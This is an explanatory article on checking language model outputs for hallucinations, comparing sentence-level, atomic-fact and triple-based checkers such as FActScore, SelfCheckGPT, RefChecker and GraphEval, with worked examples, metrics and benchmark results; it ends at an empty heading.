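# Fact-Level and Sentence-Level Hallucination Checking

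## What is checked when a text is checked by sentence or by fact?

Hallucination checking is the task of finding content in a language model's output that the evidence does not support. Language models write with the same fluency whether the content is right or wrong, so a reader cannot tell which is which from the style. A checker therefore compares the output with a *reference*, which may be a document that the user supplied, a set of search results or a database. Some checkers judge a whole answer at once, some judge each sentence, and some first break the sentences into single facts and judge each one. The choice of unit determines how precisely a checker can locate an error and how much work it has to do.

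### Wrong by the source, or wrong about the world

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it happens to be true. As models became more capable, its meaning shifted again, towards factual error. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when a user asks where he lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-domain question answering might call it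 correct.

Many papers use separate names for the two standards. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a *faithfulness* hallucination as output inconsistent with the given source, whether or not it is true, and a *factuality* hallucination as a false claim, whatever the source contains. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Another pair of terms concerns only the source. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an *intrinsic* hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an *extrinsic* hallucination as one that adds something nobody could verify from it.

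Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead treat factual error as a separate problem and say a model hallucinates only when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers, late in 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more. However, people who build checkers can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

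Designers of fact-level checkers mostly avoid this dispute. They pick a reference and count anything unsupported by that reference, or by the known facts, as hallucination. This works as long as they state which reference they picked and which source takes precedence when a document contradicts the known facts. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to make both choices explicit.

### One sentence, taken apart

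Here is a sentence that a model might write:

> The English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls first performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983.

The band recorded the song in 1981 and released it as a single in March 1982, so only the year is wrong. *Knowledge-Centric Hallucination Detection* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses this example, reworded here, to introduce RefChecker, a checker that works on triples.

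| Unit | Content | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | The English new wave band A Flock of Seagulls first performed "I Ran (So Far Away)" in 1983. | No |
| Short claim | "I Ran (So Far Away)" is a song. | Yes |
| Short claim | A Flock of Seagulls is an English band. | Yes |
| Short claim | A Flock of Seagulls is a new wave band. | Yes |
| Short claim | A Flock of Seagulls first performed "I Ran (So Far Away)". | Yes |
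| Short claim | The first performance of "I Ran (So Far Away)" took place in 1983. | No |
| Triple | (I Ran (So Far Away), first performer, A Flock of Seagulls) | Yes |
| Triple | (I Ran (So Far Away), year of first performance, 1983) | No |
| Triple | (A Flock of Seagulls, is, English new wave band) | Yes |

A *claim* is any checkable statement extracted from a text. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines an *atomic fact* as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Despite the name, an atomic fact can be false, like the one about 1983. A *triple* is a claim written in the form (subject, relation, object). A *knowledge graph* is a set of such triples, with entities as nodes and relations as the links between them.

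If the checker only returns "no" for the sentence, the reader still has to work out whether the band, the song or the year is wrong. A "no" for the date claim shows that the year is wrong. Identifying which part of a text is wrong is called *localisation*, and it is harder than detecting that the text contains an error.

No rule fixes the number of claims in a sentence. For example, "English" and "new wave" could be merged into a single claim. Claims can also overlap. In Hu and colleagues' list of short claims, one claim is roughly that somebody originally performed the song, and the next repeats this with the band's name added. They prefer triples partly because triples overlap less, but information that does not fit the three slots is lost or changed. Their date triple, for instance, uses "released in" where their sentence is about a performance.

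### From text to verdict

Most fact-level checkers follow a procedure similar to older work on automated fact-checking. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released 185,445 short claims, which annotators had written from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. Their baseline system retrieved documents for a claim, selected sentences from those documents and classified the claim against them. Because a language model's answer is not already divided into claims, a checker must first extract them, and it usually adds a scoring step at the end. In the data of Min and colleagues, a ChatGPT biography averaged about 8 sentences and 35 atomic facts, so there is considerable material to check.

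The extractor, now usually a prompted language model, turns the text into claims, each of which has to make sense alone. A checker can't verify "It was their biggest hit" until "it" is replaced with the song's name and "their" with the band's, a step researchers call *decontextualisation*. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a claim, which must not depend on unresolved pronouns, omitted predicates or neighbouring sentences.

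Next, the checker needs evidence. If the user supplied a document, the checker uses it as the reference and may not need to search. Otherwise, it retrieves text for each claim. For example, the pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for a claim and takes the best five pieces of evidence, but uses Google Search instead for some of its tests. What a verdict means depends on the source. Min and colleagues define their score as support by a chosen knowledge source because sources conflict and users trust different ones.

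A *verifier* then pairs each claim with its evidence and assigns a label, and an *aggregation* rule combines the labels into a verdict on the sentence or the answer. In the song example, an extractor might produce the three triples in the table, and a search might return an encyclopaedia entry on the single. The verifier would then accept the two triples about the band and reject the one about the year.

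*ElementCheck* (2026) still describes the long-form checkers it compares as variations on splitting, retrieving and combining. Newer systems mostly change how individual steps work. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification* verifies each claim first against separate chunks of the retrieved text and then against all of it, since some claims need evidence from several chunks. *EAVer* (2026) departs further from the earlier design. It objects that earlier methods search and verify claim by claim or stage by stage, and it trains an agent to group related claims and reuse evidence across them.

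A sentence-level checker doesn't need an extractor, because it treats each sentence as a claim. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence with further answers from the same model and uses no outside reference.

### The verdict on one claim

Computational linguists studied the verifier's task long before anyone worried about chatbots, under the name *natural language inference*. Given one text, the premise, the task is to determine what follows about another, the hypothesis. In a checker the reference is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) puts the three possible answers as truth conditions:

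- *Entailment*: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
- *Contradiction*: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false.
- *Neutral*: if the premise is true, the hypothesis could be either.

In a neutral example from the same work, the premise is "She didn't promise to help him" and the hypothesis is "She promised not to help him". The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, because she may have promised nothing.

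Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 labelled pairs of sentences. They showed people the caption of a photo and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat, and people could assume this because both sentences in a pair were about the same photo. A checker has no shared photo to rely on, which is one reason a claim has to name its subject.

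Thorne and colleagues use the labels *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough info*, which correspond roughly to the three above. They applied "refuted" strictly. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so they advised annotators to label the claim that she is Canadian "not enough info" unless they had more explicit evidence. In the running example, the date claim is neutral if the reference covers only the band's origins in England. If the reference gives the release date of March 1982, it contradicts the claim, provided the verifier also assumes that a band has performed a song by the time it releases the recording, which is a safe assumption here but is not stated in the text.

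Annotators agree least on the middle label, neutral. In Bowman and colleagues' study, Fleiss's kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees.

Many checkers avoid the difficulty by merging labels. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking consistency, counts both refuted and neutral claims as inconsistent with the source, and Min and colleagues label each relevant fact as supported or not supported. Hu and colleagues keep three labels but count every claim that isn't entailed towards an answer's hallucination rate. Liu and colleagues disagree, and would label a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it. I think merging the labels is reasonable when the reference should contain everything relevant, as with the source of a summary. When the reference is a handful of search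 results, a missing fact is weak evidence against the claim, and a score that merges refuted and neutral claims partly measures search quality.

### Combining the verdicts

Two aggregation rules are common. Under the *worst-verdict* rule, the answer gets the most severe label of any claim in it, with contradiction worse than neutral and neutral worse than entailment. Hu and colleagues use this rule when they compare units of different sizes, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification* flags an entire answer for a single unfaithful claim. Under the *average* rule, the score is the share of claims that the reference supports. For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, Min and colleagues write it as

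$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's overall score is the mean of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. Both rules remain in use in 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies several checkers that report the proportion of supported claims, and one that gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and takes the mean.

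The worst-verdict rule marks the song sentence as contradicted however one splits it. The average rule gives it 4/5 with the five short claims and 2/3 with the three triples, although the text and the error are the same. So average scores from two checkers are hard to compare unless both split text the same way. The average rule also weights every fact equally and does not count what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing less.

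The worst-verdict rule has the opposite weakness, because it treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with thirty. It also flags a flawless answer if the verifier wrongly rejects even one claim. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag about half of all flawless answers with 35 claims.

### Measuring a checker

To find out how good a checker is, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. Suppose that 100 claims include 10 false ones, and that a checker flags 8 claims, 6 of them rightly. Its *precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false, 6/8 or 75%. Its *recall* is the share of false claims that it flagged, 6/10 or 60%. (When Min and colleagues write of "factual precision" they mean something else, the share of a model's facts that a source supports.) *F1* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number,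 their harmonic mean,

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which here comes to 0.67 and stays low if either of the two is low.

*Macro-F1* is the plain mean of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A checker that never flags anything would be right about 90 of the 100 claims, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47 because its F1 on false claims is zero. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, warn that some researchers use the same name for a different formula, which averages precision and recall across labels before combining them, and that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

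Many checkers return a score, so someone must choose the threshold above which a claim counts as false. Each threshold gives one precision and one recall value, and the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUC-PR) summarises these pairs across all thresholds. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend such curves for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. An AUC-PR means little unless it is compared with the result of random guessing, which depends on how common the target class is. In the data of Manakul and colleagues, about 73% of sentences contain an error, so random guessing scores an AUC-PR of 72.96 out of 100 for finding those sentences and 27.04 for finding the accurate ones.

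When a checker gives each whole answer a score, researchers report the *correlation* between its scores and human scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how similarly they rank the answers. Neither coefficient would drop if the checker overstated every answer's hallucination rate by twenty points.

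## Why can a sentence-level check miss a false detail?

A sentence-level checker can miss a false detail by accepting the whole sentence, or by rejecting it without showing which detail is false. In the second case, a reader may change the wrong detail and leave the error in place. Researchers give several reasons for these misses. One label has to cover several facts, true material can outweigh the false part, a single search has to find evidence for everything in the sentence, and a false fact can carry over into other sentences. Researchers have good measurements of how often sentences mix true and false facts, but the other explanations rest on partial evidence or on argument alone.

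### Sentences that are partly true

Before FActScore, evaluators who worked sentence by sentence handled partly correct sentences in two ways. Some accepted a sentence only if the source supported everything in it, which, like the worst-verdict rule, hides how much of a text is wrong. Others added a "partially supported" label, which Min and colleagues consider subjective and likely to lower agreement between annotators. FActScore instead counts atomic facts, which Min and colleagues compare to the "content units" that summarisation researchers were already using in 2004.

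Min and colleagues score a text by the share of its facts that the source supports. They assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because the two roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the score, repeats the same assumptions.

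FActScore sampled 183 people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, balancing the sample by fame and region. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, each wrote a biography of every person or declined to. InstructGPT then broke the sentences into facts, and human annotators corrected the result, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the score depends partly on the extractor. A second group, experienced in fact-checking, labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. The annotation cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. About 70% of the disagreements were over facts that are debatable even after the sentence has been split,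 such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, "was a producer".

ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For example, one sentence says that Ylona Garcia appeared in three named television programmes. Annotators found support for only one of the three appearances, so labelling the whole sentence either supported or unsupported would be wrong about part of it.

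In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well sentence-level scores identify false facts. They used SelfCheckGPT, a sentence-level method, to score sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, then gave each fact the score of its sentence. If a fact occurred in several sentences, they averaged the scores. They compared these scores with those from their own method, which scores each fact separately.

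| Error | Sentence scores applied to facts | Facts scored separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False facts missed, of 3,705 | 202 | 175 |
| True facts wrongly flagged, of 1,783 | 1,213 | 832 |

The sentence scores missed only slightly more false facts than the fact scores did (5.5% against 4.7%), but they wrongly flagged many more true facts (68% against 47%). So in this test, sentence-level checking mostly did harm by flagging true details next to a false one. However, two-thirds of the facts in these biographies are false, and a checker that flagged everything would have missed none of them. The balance could be quite different in text with few errors. GPT-4o, not people, decided which facts were false.

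### Ten sentences, thirty facts

Suppose an answer has ten sentences with three facts each, four of the thirty facts are false, and the checker makes no mistakes. The four errors might fall in four different sentences, or in two sentences with two errors each.

| | Errors in four sentences | Errors in two sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence error rate | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Fact error rate | 4/30 = 13% | 4/30 = 13% |
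| Facts to recheck after sentence verdicts | 12 | 6 |
| True facts among them | 8 | 2 |
| Facts to recheck after fact verdicts | 4 | 4 |

The sentence error rate halves, although the answer contains just as many false facts. The rate also depends on sentence length. If the writer joined the ten sentences into five, with six facts each, the same four errors could make four of the five sentences (80%) false.

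A reviewer with sentence verdicts has to recheck twelve facts when the four errors are spread out and six when they fall in two sentences. A reviewer with fact verdicts has to recheck four either way. In the two-sentence case, a reviewer who knows only that a sentence is wrong may also correct one error in each sentence and move on, leaving two of the four in the text.

Sentence scores can also exaggerate a difference between easy and hard topics, because a sentence passes only if all of its facts pass. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's precision was 50% lower for the most obscure people than for the best-known ones when measured by atomic facts, and 64% lower when measured by sentences.

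### Splitting the atomic fact

An atomic fact may still be wrong in more than one way. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) give the example of a news summary that says a man died of measles. According to the article, the man had measles and had died, but nobody had yet established the cause of death. The atomic fact "The man died of measles" gets the label "not supported", but a reader can't tell from the label whether the death or the cause is in doubt.

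Their method, QASemConsistency, goes down to the single relation between a *predicate*, here a word for an event or state, and one of its *arguments*, such as who took part, when or why. The idea comes from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a branch of formal semantics that treats a sentence as a set of statements about events. In its notation, the claim about the man reads roughly

$$\exists e\,(\text{Dying}(e) \wedge \text{Patient}(e, \text{the man}) \wedge \text{Cause}(e, \text{measles})),$$

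that is, there was an event $e$, it was a dying, the man was the one who died and measles was the cause. Only the last part lacks support. Few people can read such formulas, so Cattan and colleagues turn each relation into a short question with its answer. Here are some of the pairs for the summary, slightly reworded:

| Predicate | Question | Answer | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| died | Who died? | A man | Yes |
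| died | How did someone die? | From measles | No |
| got | What did someone get? | Measles | Yes |
| failed | What failed to do something? | A post-mortem examination | Yes |
| failed | What did it fail to do? | Establish how he got the illness | No |

A 3-billion-parameter language model trained as a parser writes the pairs for verbs and for nouns that name events, and Gemini Flash handles sentences such as "John is a musician". The overall score is the share of supported pairs. The whole summary scores 7/12, while FActScore's method gives it 1/5 because four of the method's five claims contain something unsupported.

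Cattan and colleagues had annotators check 3,098 such pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers from search engines that cite sources. Annotators first marked a pair as unsupported if the reference never mentioned or implied its answer, then judged the remaining pairs. Each pair had three annotators, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.72 for the summaries, 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. Earlier projects had reached 0.58 with labels for sentences and 0.35 when annotators highlighted unsupported words. The 0.35 is the fairer comparison because it comes from the collection that supplied the news summaries, although the annotators and their training were different.

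A sentence produced 6.3 question-answer pairs on average, compared with 4.1 claims using FActScore's method. For 27% of the predicates, only some of the pairs were supported, so even a checker that judged one event at a time would often have to give a single label to a mix of supported and unsupported details. The question-answer method doesn't separate adjectives from nouns, however. If the text describes damage to John's blue car but the car is red in the reference, the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" still combines a true part with a false one.

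Automatic detectors did worse than people. Cattan and colleagues gave them the finished pairs and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported pairs. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, the best model tested, reached 75.7% on summaries, 82.4% on biographies and 79.2% on search answers. MiniCheck, a verifier with only 770 million parameters, came within 3 to 6 points of it. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. When Cattan and colleagues had a small model turn the questions and answers into plain statements, the balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell by 3 to 6 points. They suggest that the question form helps because it shows which part of the statement to check.

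### When the true part outweighs the false part

A verifier may accept a sentence with five true details and one false one because most of it matches the source. Human annotators' judgments provide some evidence for this. Cattan and colleagues used 74 single-sentence news summaries in which earlier annotators had highlighted any words that the article did not support. New annotators, who judged question-answer pairs, found unsupported relations in ten summaries that the earlier group had marked as fully supported. Cattan and colleagues reviewed the ten and found that seven contained an error, two were ambiguous, and the new annotators had misjudged one. The new annotators did not pass any summary that the earlier group had flagged.

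In one of the seven, the summary says the United States suspended its part in talks "to try to broker a cessation of hostilities" in Syria. The article describes channels set up to *sustain* a cessation. The difference is one verb in a sentence of 24 words, and a reader could easily miss it. Still, the earlier annotators were different people with different instructions, and they highlighted words rather than giving one verdict per sentence. The comparison supports the idea that separate questions make people look at every detail, but it can't separate that effect from the effects of these other differences.

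Averaging the scores of a sentence's facts can also hide a false detail. Sawczyn and colleagues give each fact a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the fact is more likely to be a hallucination, and then combine the scores into one for the sentence. If one fact scores 0.9 and three score 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the same as for a sentence with four facts at 0.3 each, while the maximum is 0.9. They tested the mean and the maximum with three versions of their method on two datasets, and the maximum was better at finding hallucinated sentences every time.

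Using the maximum instead of the average improved AUC-PR by less than 2 points on the GPT-3 biographies, where 73% of sentences contain an error, and by about 5 to 12 points on a set of answers to varied questions, where 22% do. Averaging would be expected to do more harm where a false fact usually appears among true ones, which may explain the difference, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. The experiment shows that dilution occurs when a checker averages, but it doesn't test whether a language model does something similar when it reads a sentence whole.

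### One search for the whole sentence

When the user supplies no document, a sentence-level checker has to find evidence for every fact in the sentence with one search query. For the sentence about Ylona Garcia, it would need evidence on three programmes. If the search returned only pages about the best-known one, the verifier would have good evidence for that fact but none to check the false ones.

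The quality of the evidence affects verdicts. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier without any retrieved text, its estimate of InstructGPT's score was off by 39.6 points. With passages from Wikipedia, it was off by 5.1. They also sorted 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI by what it took to show the problem. In 13 cases a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact, but in seven someone had to read a whole page and notice that something was missing. For instance, PerplexityAI credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A query based on a general sentence about her life might easily miss the film's page.

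None of this tests the mechanism. Min and colleagues searched separately for each fact but did not compare this with one search per sentence. A fair test would keep the verifier and the number of passages fixed and change only the query. Otherwise, a checker that runs four searches would read more text than one that runs a single search.

### Errors that run on into later sentences

Sawczyn and colleagues argue that a false fact repeated across several sentences can mislead a sentence-level check, because the truth of one sentence may depend on earlier ones. They don't test this claim separately. Suppose the sentence that wrongly dates the first performance of "I Ran (So Far Away)" to 1983 is followed by "The single entered the charts later that year." A checker that reads the second sentence alone has no year to verify and may accept the sentence. If it first replaces "that year" with 1983,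 it flags two sentences for one mistake.

Fact-level checkers also have this problem, because the extractor copies the error into other claims when it fills in missing context. FActScore's annotators used the label "irrelevant" partly for facts that build on an unsupported one. For example, they applied it to the statement that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme, because nothing supported the claim that Ylona Garcia appeared in it. In Min and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT, 42.3% of facts are supported, 43.2% are unsupported and 14.0% are irrelevant, mostly for this reason. The remaining 0.5% represents questions that the model declined. The published score of 42.5% counts irrelevant facts in the denominator, and without them it would be about 49%. One false fact can therefore lower the score several times.

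Min and colleagues also found that facts later in a biography were wrong more often, for all three models. They name two likely causes. Early errors may lead to more errors, and biographies tend to begin with nationality and profession, which appear more often in training data. Their data don't show how much each contributes.

### What the whole sentence has going for it

A list of facts can lose the relations between parts of a sentence. Cattan and colleagues admit that their method treats "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as equivalent, although cause and effect are reversed. Each question-answer pair would pass, and only a verifier that reads the whole sentence might detect the error. *ElementCheck* keeps most of this context by prompting a model to replace pronouns and vague references, remove opinions and other unverifiable material,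 and otherwise leave the sentence as it is.

A sentence-level verifier can notice a false detail even though it returns only one label. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) tested whether several models could look for one type of factual error at a time and ignore all others. The models failed, marking sentences as inconsistent whatever type of error they contained. They could therefore react to a false detail without being able to say what kind it was. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which sentences to distrust.

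A prompt can also ask for more than a label. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) counts a partly supported sentence as not supported and instructs the model to verify every piece of information in it. A prompt in *InFi-Check* (2026) has the model go through a summary sentence by sentence and give the relevant sentences from the document, a verdict, the place and type of any error, and a corrected version. The unit is still the sentence, but a correct output would locate the error. It is hard to establish how reliably models do this. According to *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), most research on localisation builds checkers without testing how well they perform, and most tests of checkers consider only a single score for the whole output.

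Extracting facts may not help when the task is only to find sentences that contain errors. On the GPT-3 biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues measured an AUC-PR of 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT and 92.45 for the best version of their own method. When the task was to find the false facts, SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores reached 86.18, while the fact scores from Sawczyn and colleagues' method reached 93.41.

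## How are triples checked against a source text?

RefChecker, the source of the song example, checks each triple in an answer against a supplied document or a set of search results. Later systems keep this basic approach, but some turn the source into triples too, and two from 2026 have gone back to claims in ordinary sentences.

### Extracting and labelling triples in RefChecker

The extractor reads the user's question along with the answer, since an answer may make no sense alone. In one example from Hu and colleagues' prompt, the question is how many years Andre Weiss spent at the University of Dijon, and the answer is only "11 years". With the question, the extractor can write (Andre Weiss at University of Dijon in Paris, duration, 11 years). The prompt also instructs the model to extract every statement, whether or not it is true. Hu and colleagues first used GPT-4 as the extractor,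 then trained Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, on triples that a larger open model had extracted from 10,000 answers. The trained Mistral 7B came close to GPT-4's quality.

The verifier labels every triple as entailment, contradiction or neutral. When GPT-4 is the verifier, it receives the question, the reference and one triple, and replies with a single word. If the reference consists of several passages, a triple is labeled entailment if any passage supports it. It is labeled contradiction only if at least one passage conflicts with it and none supports it. So if one search result dates a song to 1982 and another to 1983, RefChecker should accept either year.

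Small verifiers can't process a long reference all at once, so for them RefChecker cuts the text into pieces of, for example, 200 tokens (words or parts of words), compares the triple with each piece and combines the results. Besides GPT-4, Hu and colleagues tried two small models, RoBERTa-NLI and AlignScore, which other researchers had trained for this kind of comparison. They also built verifiers from Mistral 7B by feeding its internal activations to a simple classifier, which they trained on entailment examples. The Mistral verifiers were weakest on long search results, perhaps because they were trained on paragraphs of under 100 tokens.

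A verifier may also ignore the reference and answer from memory. To test this, Hu and colleagues replaced the information about a triple's subject or object in the reference with "####", which should make neutral the correct label. With masked search results as the reference, RoBERTa-NLI labelled 80% of the triples from GPT-3.5's answers neutral. GPT-4 labelled only 35% neutral and 59% entailed, although it was instructed not to use its own knowledge. A GPT-4 model also did the masking, and if it left a clue in a passage, some of the non-neutral labels might be correct.

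After labeling every triple, RefChecker reports the share of each label in the answer. Users who want a single number can set entailment to 1, neutral to 0 and contradiction to −1, then take the average. An answer with one supported and one contradicted triple would then score zero, the same as an answer with two triples that the reference doesn't cover.

When a triple fails the check, readers still need to know which words in the answer are wrong. RefChecker looks for stretches of the answer whose *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning, is close to the embedding of part of the triple. Hu and colleagues consider this method rudimentary because it is slow and often leaves the boundaries of the matching text unclear.

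### Three hundred prompts, seven models

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark with 100 prompts for each of three situations. In *zero context*, models answer questions from memory, and the reference is a Wikipedia passage that annotators marked as containing the answer. In *noisy context*, models answer from web search results, many of them irrelevant. In *accurate context*, the prompt supplies a document, and models summarise it, extract information from it or answer questions about it.

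Seven models, from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to the small Alpaca 7B, each answered all 300 prompts, producing 2,100 answers. Claude 2 then extracted triples from the answers, and six language-processing experts labelled about 11,000 of them. For the 23% of triples that two people labelled, agreement was 95%.

On average, the reference supported 40% of an answer's triples in zero context, 76% in noisy context and 88% in accurate context. Hu and colleagues selected hard prompts, so these rates are not typical. For each context setting, they drew 1,000 examples at random, collected answers from four models, had one of the four judge all the answers, and kept the 100 examples with the most apparent hallucinations. The seven models in the benchmark include all four.

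### Do triples beat sentences?

To compare units, Hu and colleagues split the 2,100 answers in four ways and ran six verifiers on each version. They gave each answer the worst verdict that any of its units received, then scored these results against human labels using macro-F1 over the three labels.

| Verifier | Whole answer | Sentences | Short claims | Triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
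| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Mistral, nearest neighbours | 45.4 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 55.3 |
| Mistral, support vector machine | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 59.8 |
| Mistral, small neural network | 44.0 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| Mean | 47.5 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 57.4 |

Triples scored highest with every verifier. On average, they scored almost 10 points above whole answers and 4 above sentences. Sentences scored almost 6 points above whole answers and nearly 4 above short claims (Hu and colleagues round these gaps to 5 and 3.5). Hu and colleagues attribute the short claims' lower scores partly to overlap between claims and poor extraction. The number of claims could also matter, since under the worst-verdict rule each one is another chance for a false alarm.

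Checking triples instead of whole answers helped some verifiers much more than others. GPT-4 gained only 3 points, while the other five gained between 10 and 14. Small entailment models are trained mostly on short hypotheses, so an answer of 50 or 60 words may be unlike most of their training data. If that is the reason, a stronger verifier has less to gain from splitting answers into triples, but one strong model isn't enough to establish this.

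The experiment scores only verdicts on whole answers, so it is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks. If the verifier accepts an answer's one contradicted triple but wrongly rejects another triple, the answer still gets the correct label.

The labels may also favour triples. People labelled only triples, so the "correct" verdict on an answer has to come from its triples. If an answer reverses cause and effect and Claude 2's triples lose the link, the benchmark treats the answer as fully supported, and a verifier that reads the whole sentence and notices the error is marked wrong. Annotators also discarded triples that misrepresented the answer. If the experiment used the remaining ones, people had checked its triples for quality but not its short claims.

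Hu and colleagues also measured how well several checkers' hallucination rates correlate with human ones. For zero-context answers in their own benchmark, Pearson's coefficient was 0.84 for RefChecker with GPT-4 in both roles, 0.60 for FacTool, a 2023 checker that extracts short claims with GPT-4, 0.43 for FActScore and 0.35 for SelfCheckGPT. On the GPT-3 biographies, where people had labelled sentences, RefChecker's best result was 0.81 and SelfCheckGPT's was 0.78. RefChecker's lead over SelfCheckGPT shrank from 49 points to under 3, even though only RefChecker could consult a reference. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the switch to sentence labels can't account for the whole change. Because the lead depends so much on the dataset, it is a poor guide to how much triples improve checking.

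### The same verifier with and without a graph

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *GraphEval*, keeping the verifier fixed and using labels that people had assigned to whole texts. GraphEval prompts a language model, Claude 2 in their experiments, to find the entities in an output, work out which expressions refer to the same entity, and write the relations between entities as triples, which together form a small knowledge graph. An entailment model then compares each triple with the source and returns the probability that the two are inconsistent. If this probability exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval flags the whole output and returns the triples that failed.

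Sansford and colleagues compared this method with giving the same entailment model the whole output at once. They tested three such models on three collections of news summaries and reported higher balanced accuracy with the graph step. The largest collection, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries by 16 systems. People had rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counted as inconsistent. With HHEM, a small verifier from the company Vectara, balanced accuracy on SummEval rose from 66.0% to 71.5%.

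These ratings predate GraphEval and don't involve triples, so the gain can't come from labels that favour triples. It might still come from splitting the text into smaller parts, whether or not those parts are triples. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) tested sentence-by-sentence checking on the same data, along with GraphEval+, a modified version of GraphEval.

| What the verifier compares | Balanced accuracy on SummEval |
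| --- | --- |
| Whole summary with source | 66.0% |
| Each triple with source (GraphEval) | 71.5% |
| Each sentence with source | 67.0% |
| Each sentence, plus its neighbours, with source | 70.0% |
| Each triple with the nearest source triples (GraphEval+) | 53.0% |

For the sentence versions, Agrawal first replaced pronouns and other references with the names of the entities. Adding the sentences before and after brought the result within 1.5 points of GraphEval. So most of GraphEval's advantage over checking whole summaries may come from using shorter units with clear references, and little from the triple format. However, the comparison is flawed because Agrawal took the first two figures from Sansford and colleagues, whose version of HHEM was built on DeBERTa, but ran the other methods with a T5 model. That difference could easily account for a gap of 1.5 points.

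### Correcting only the failed triples

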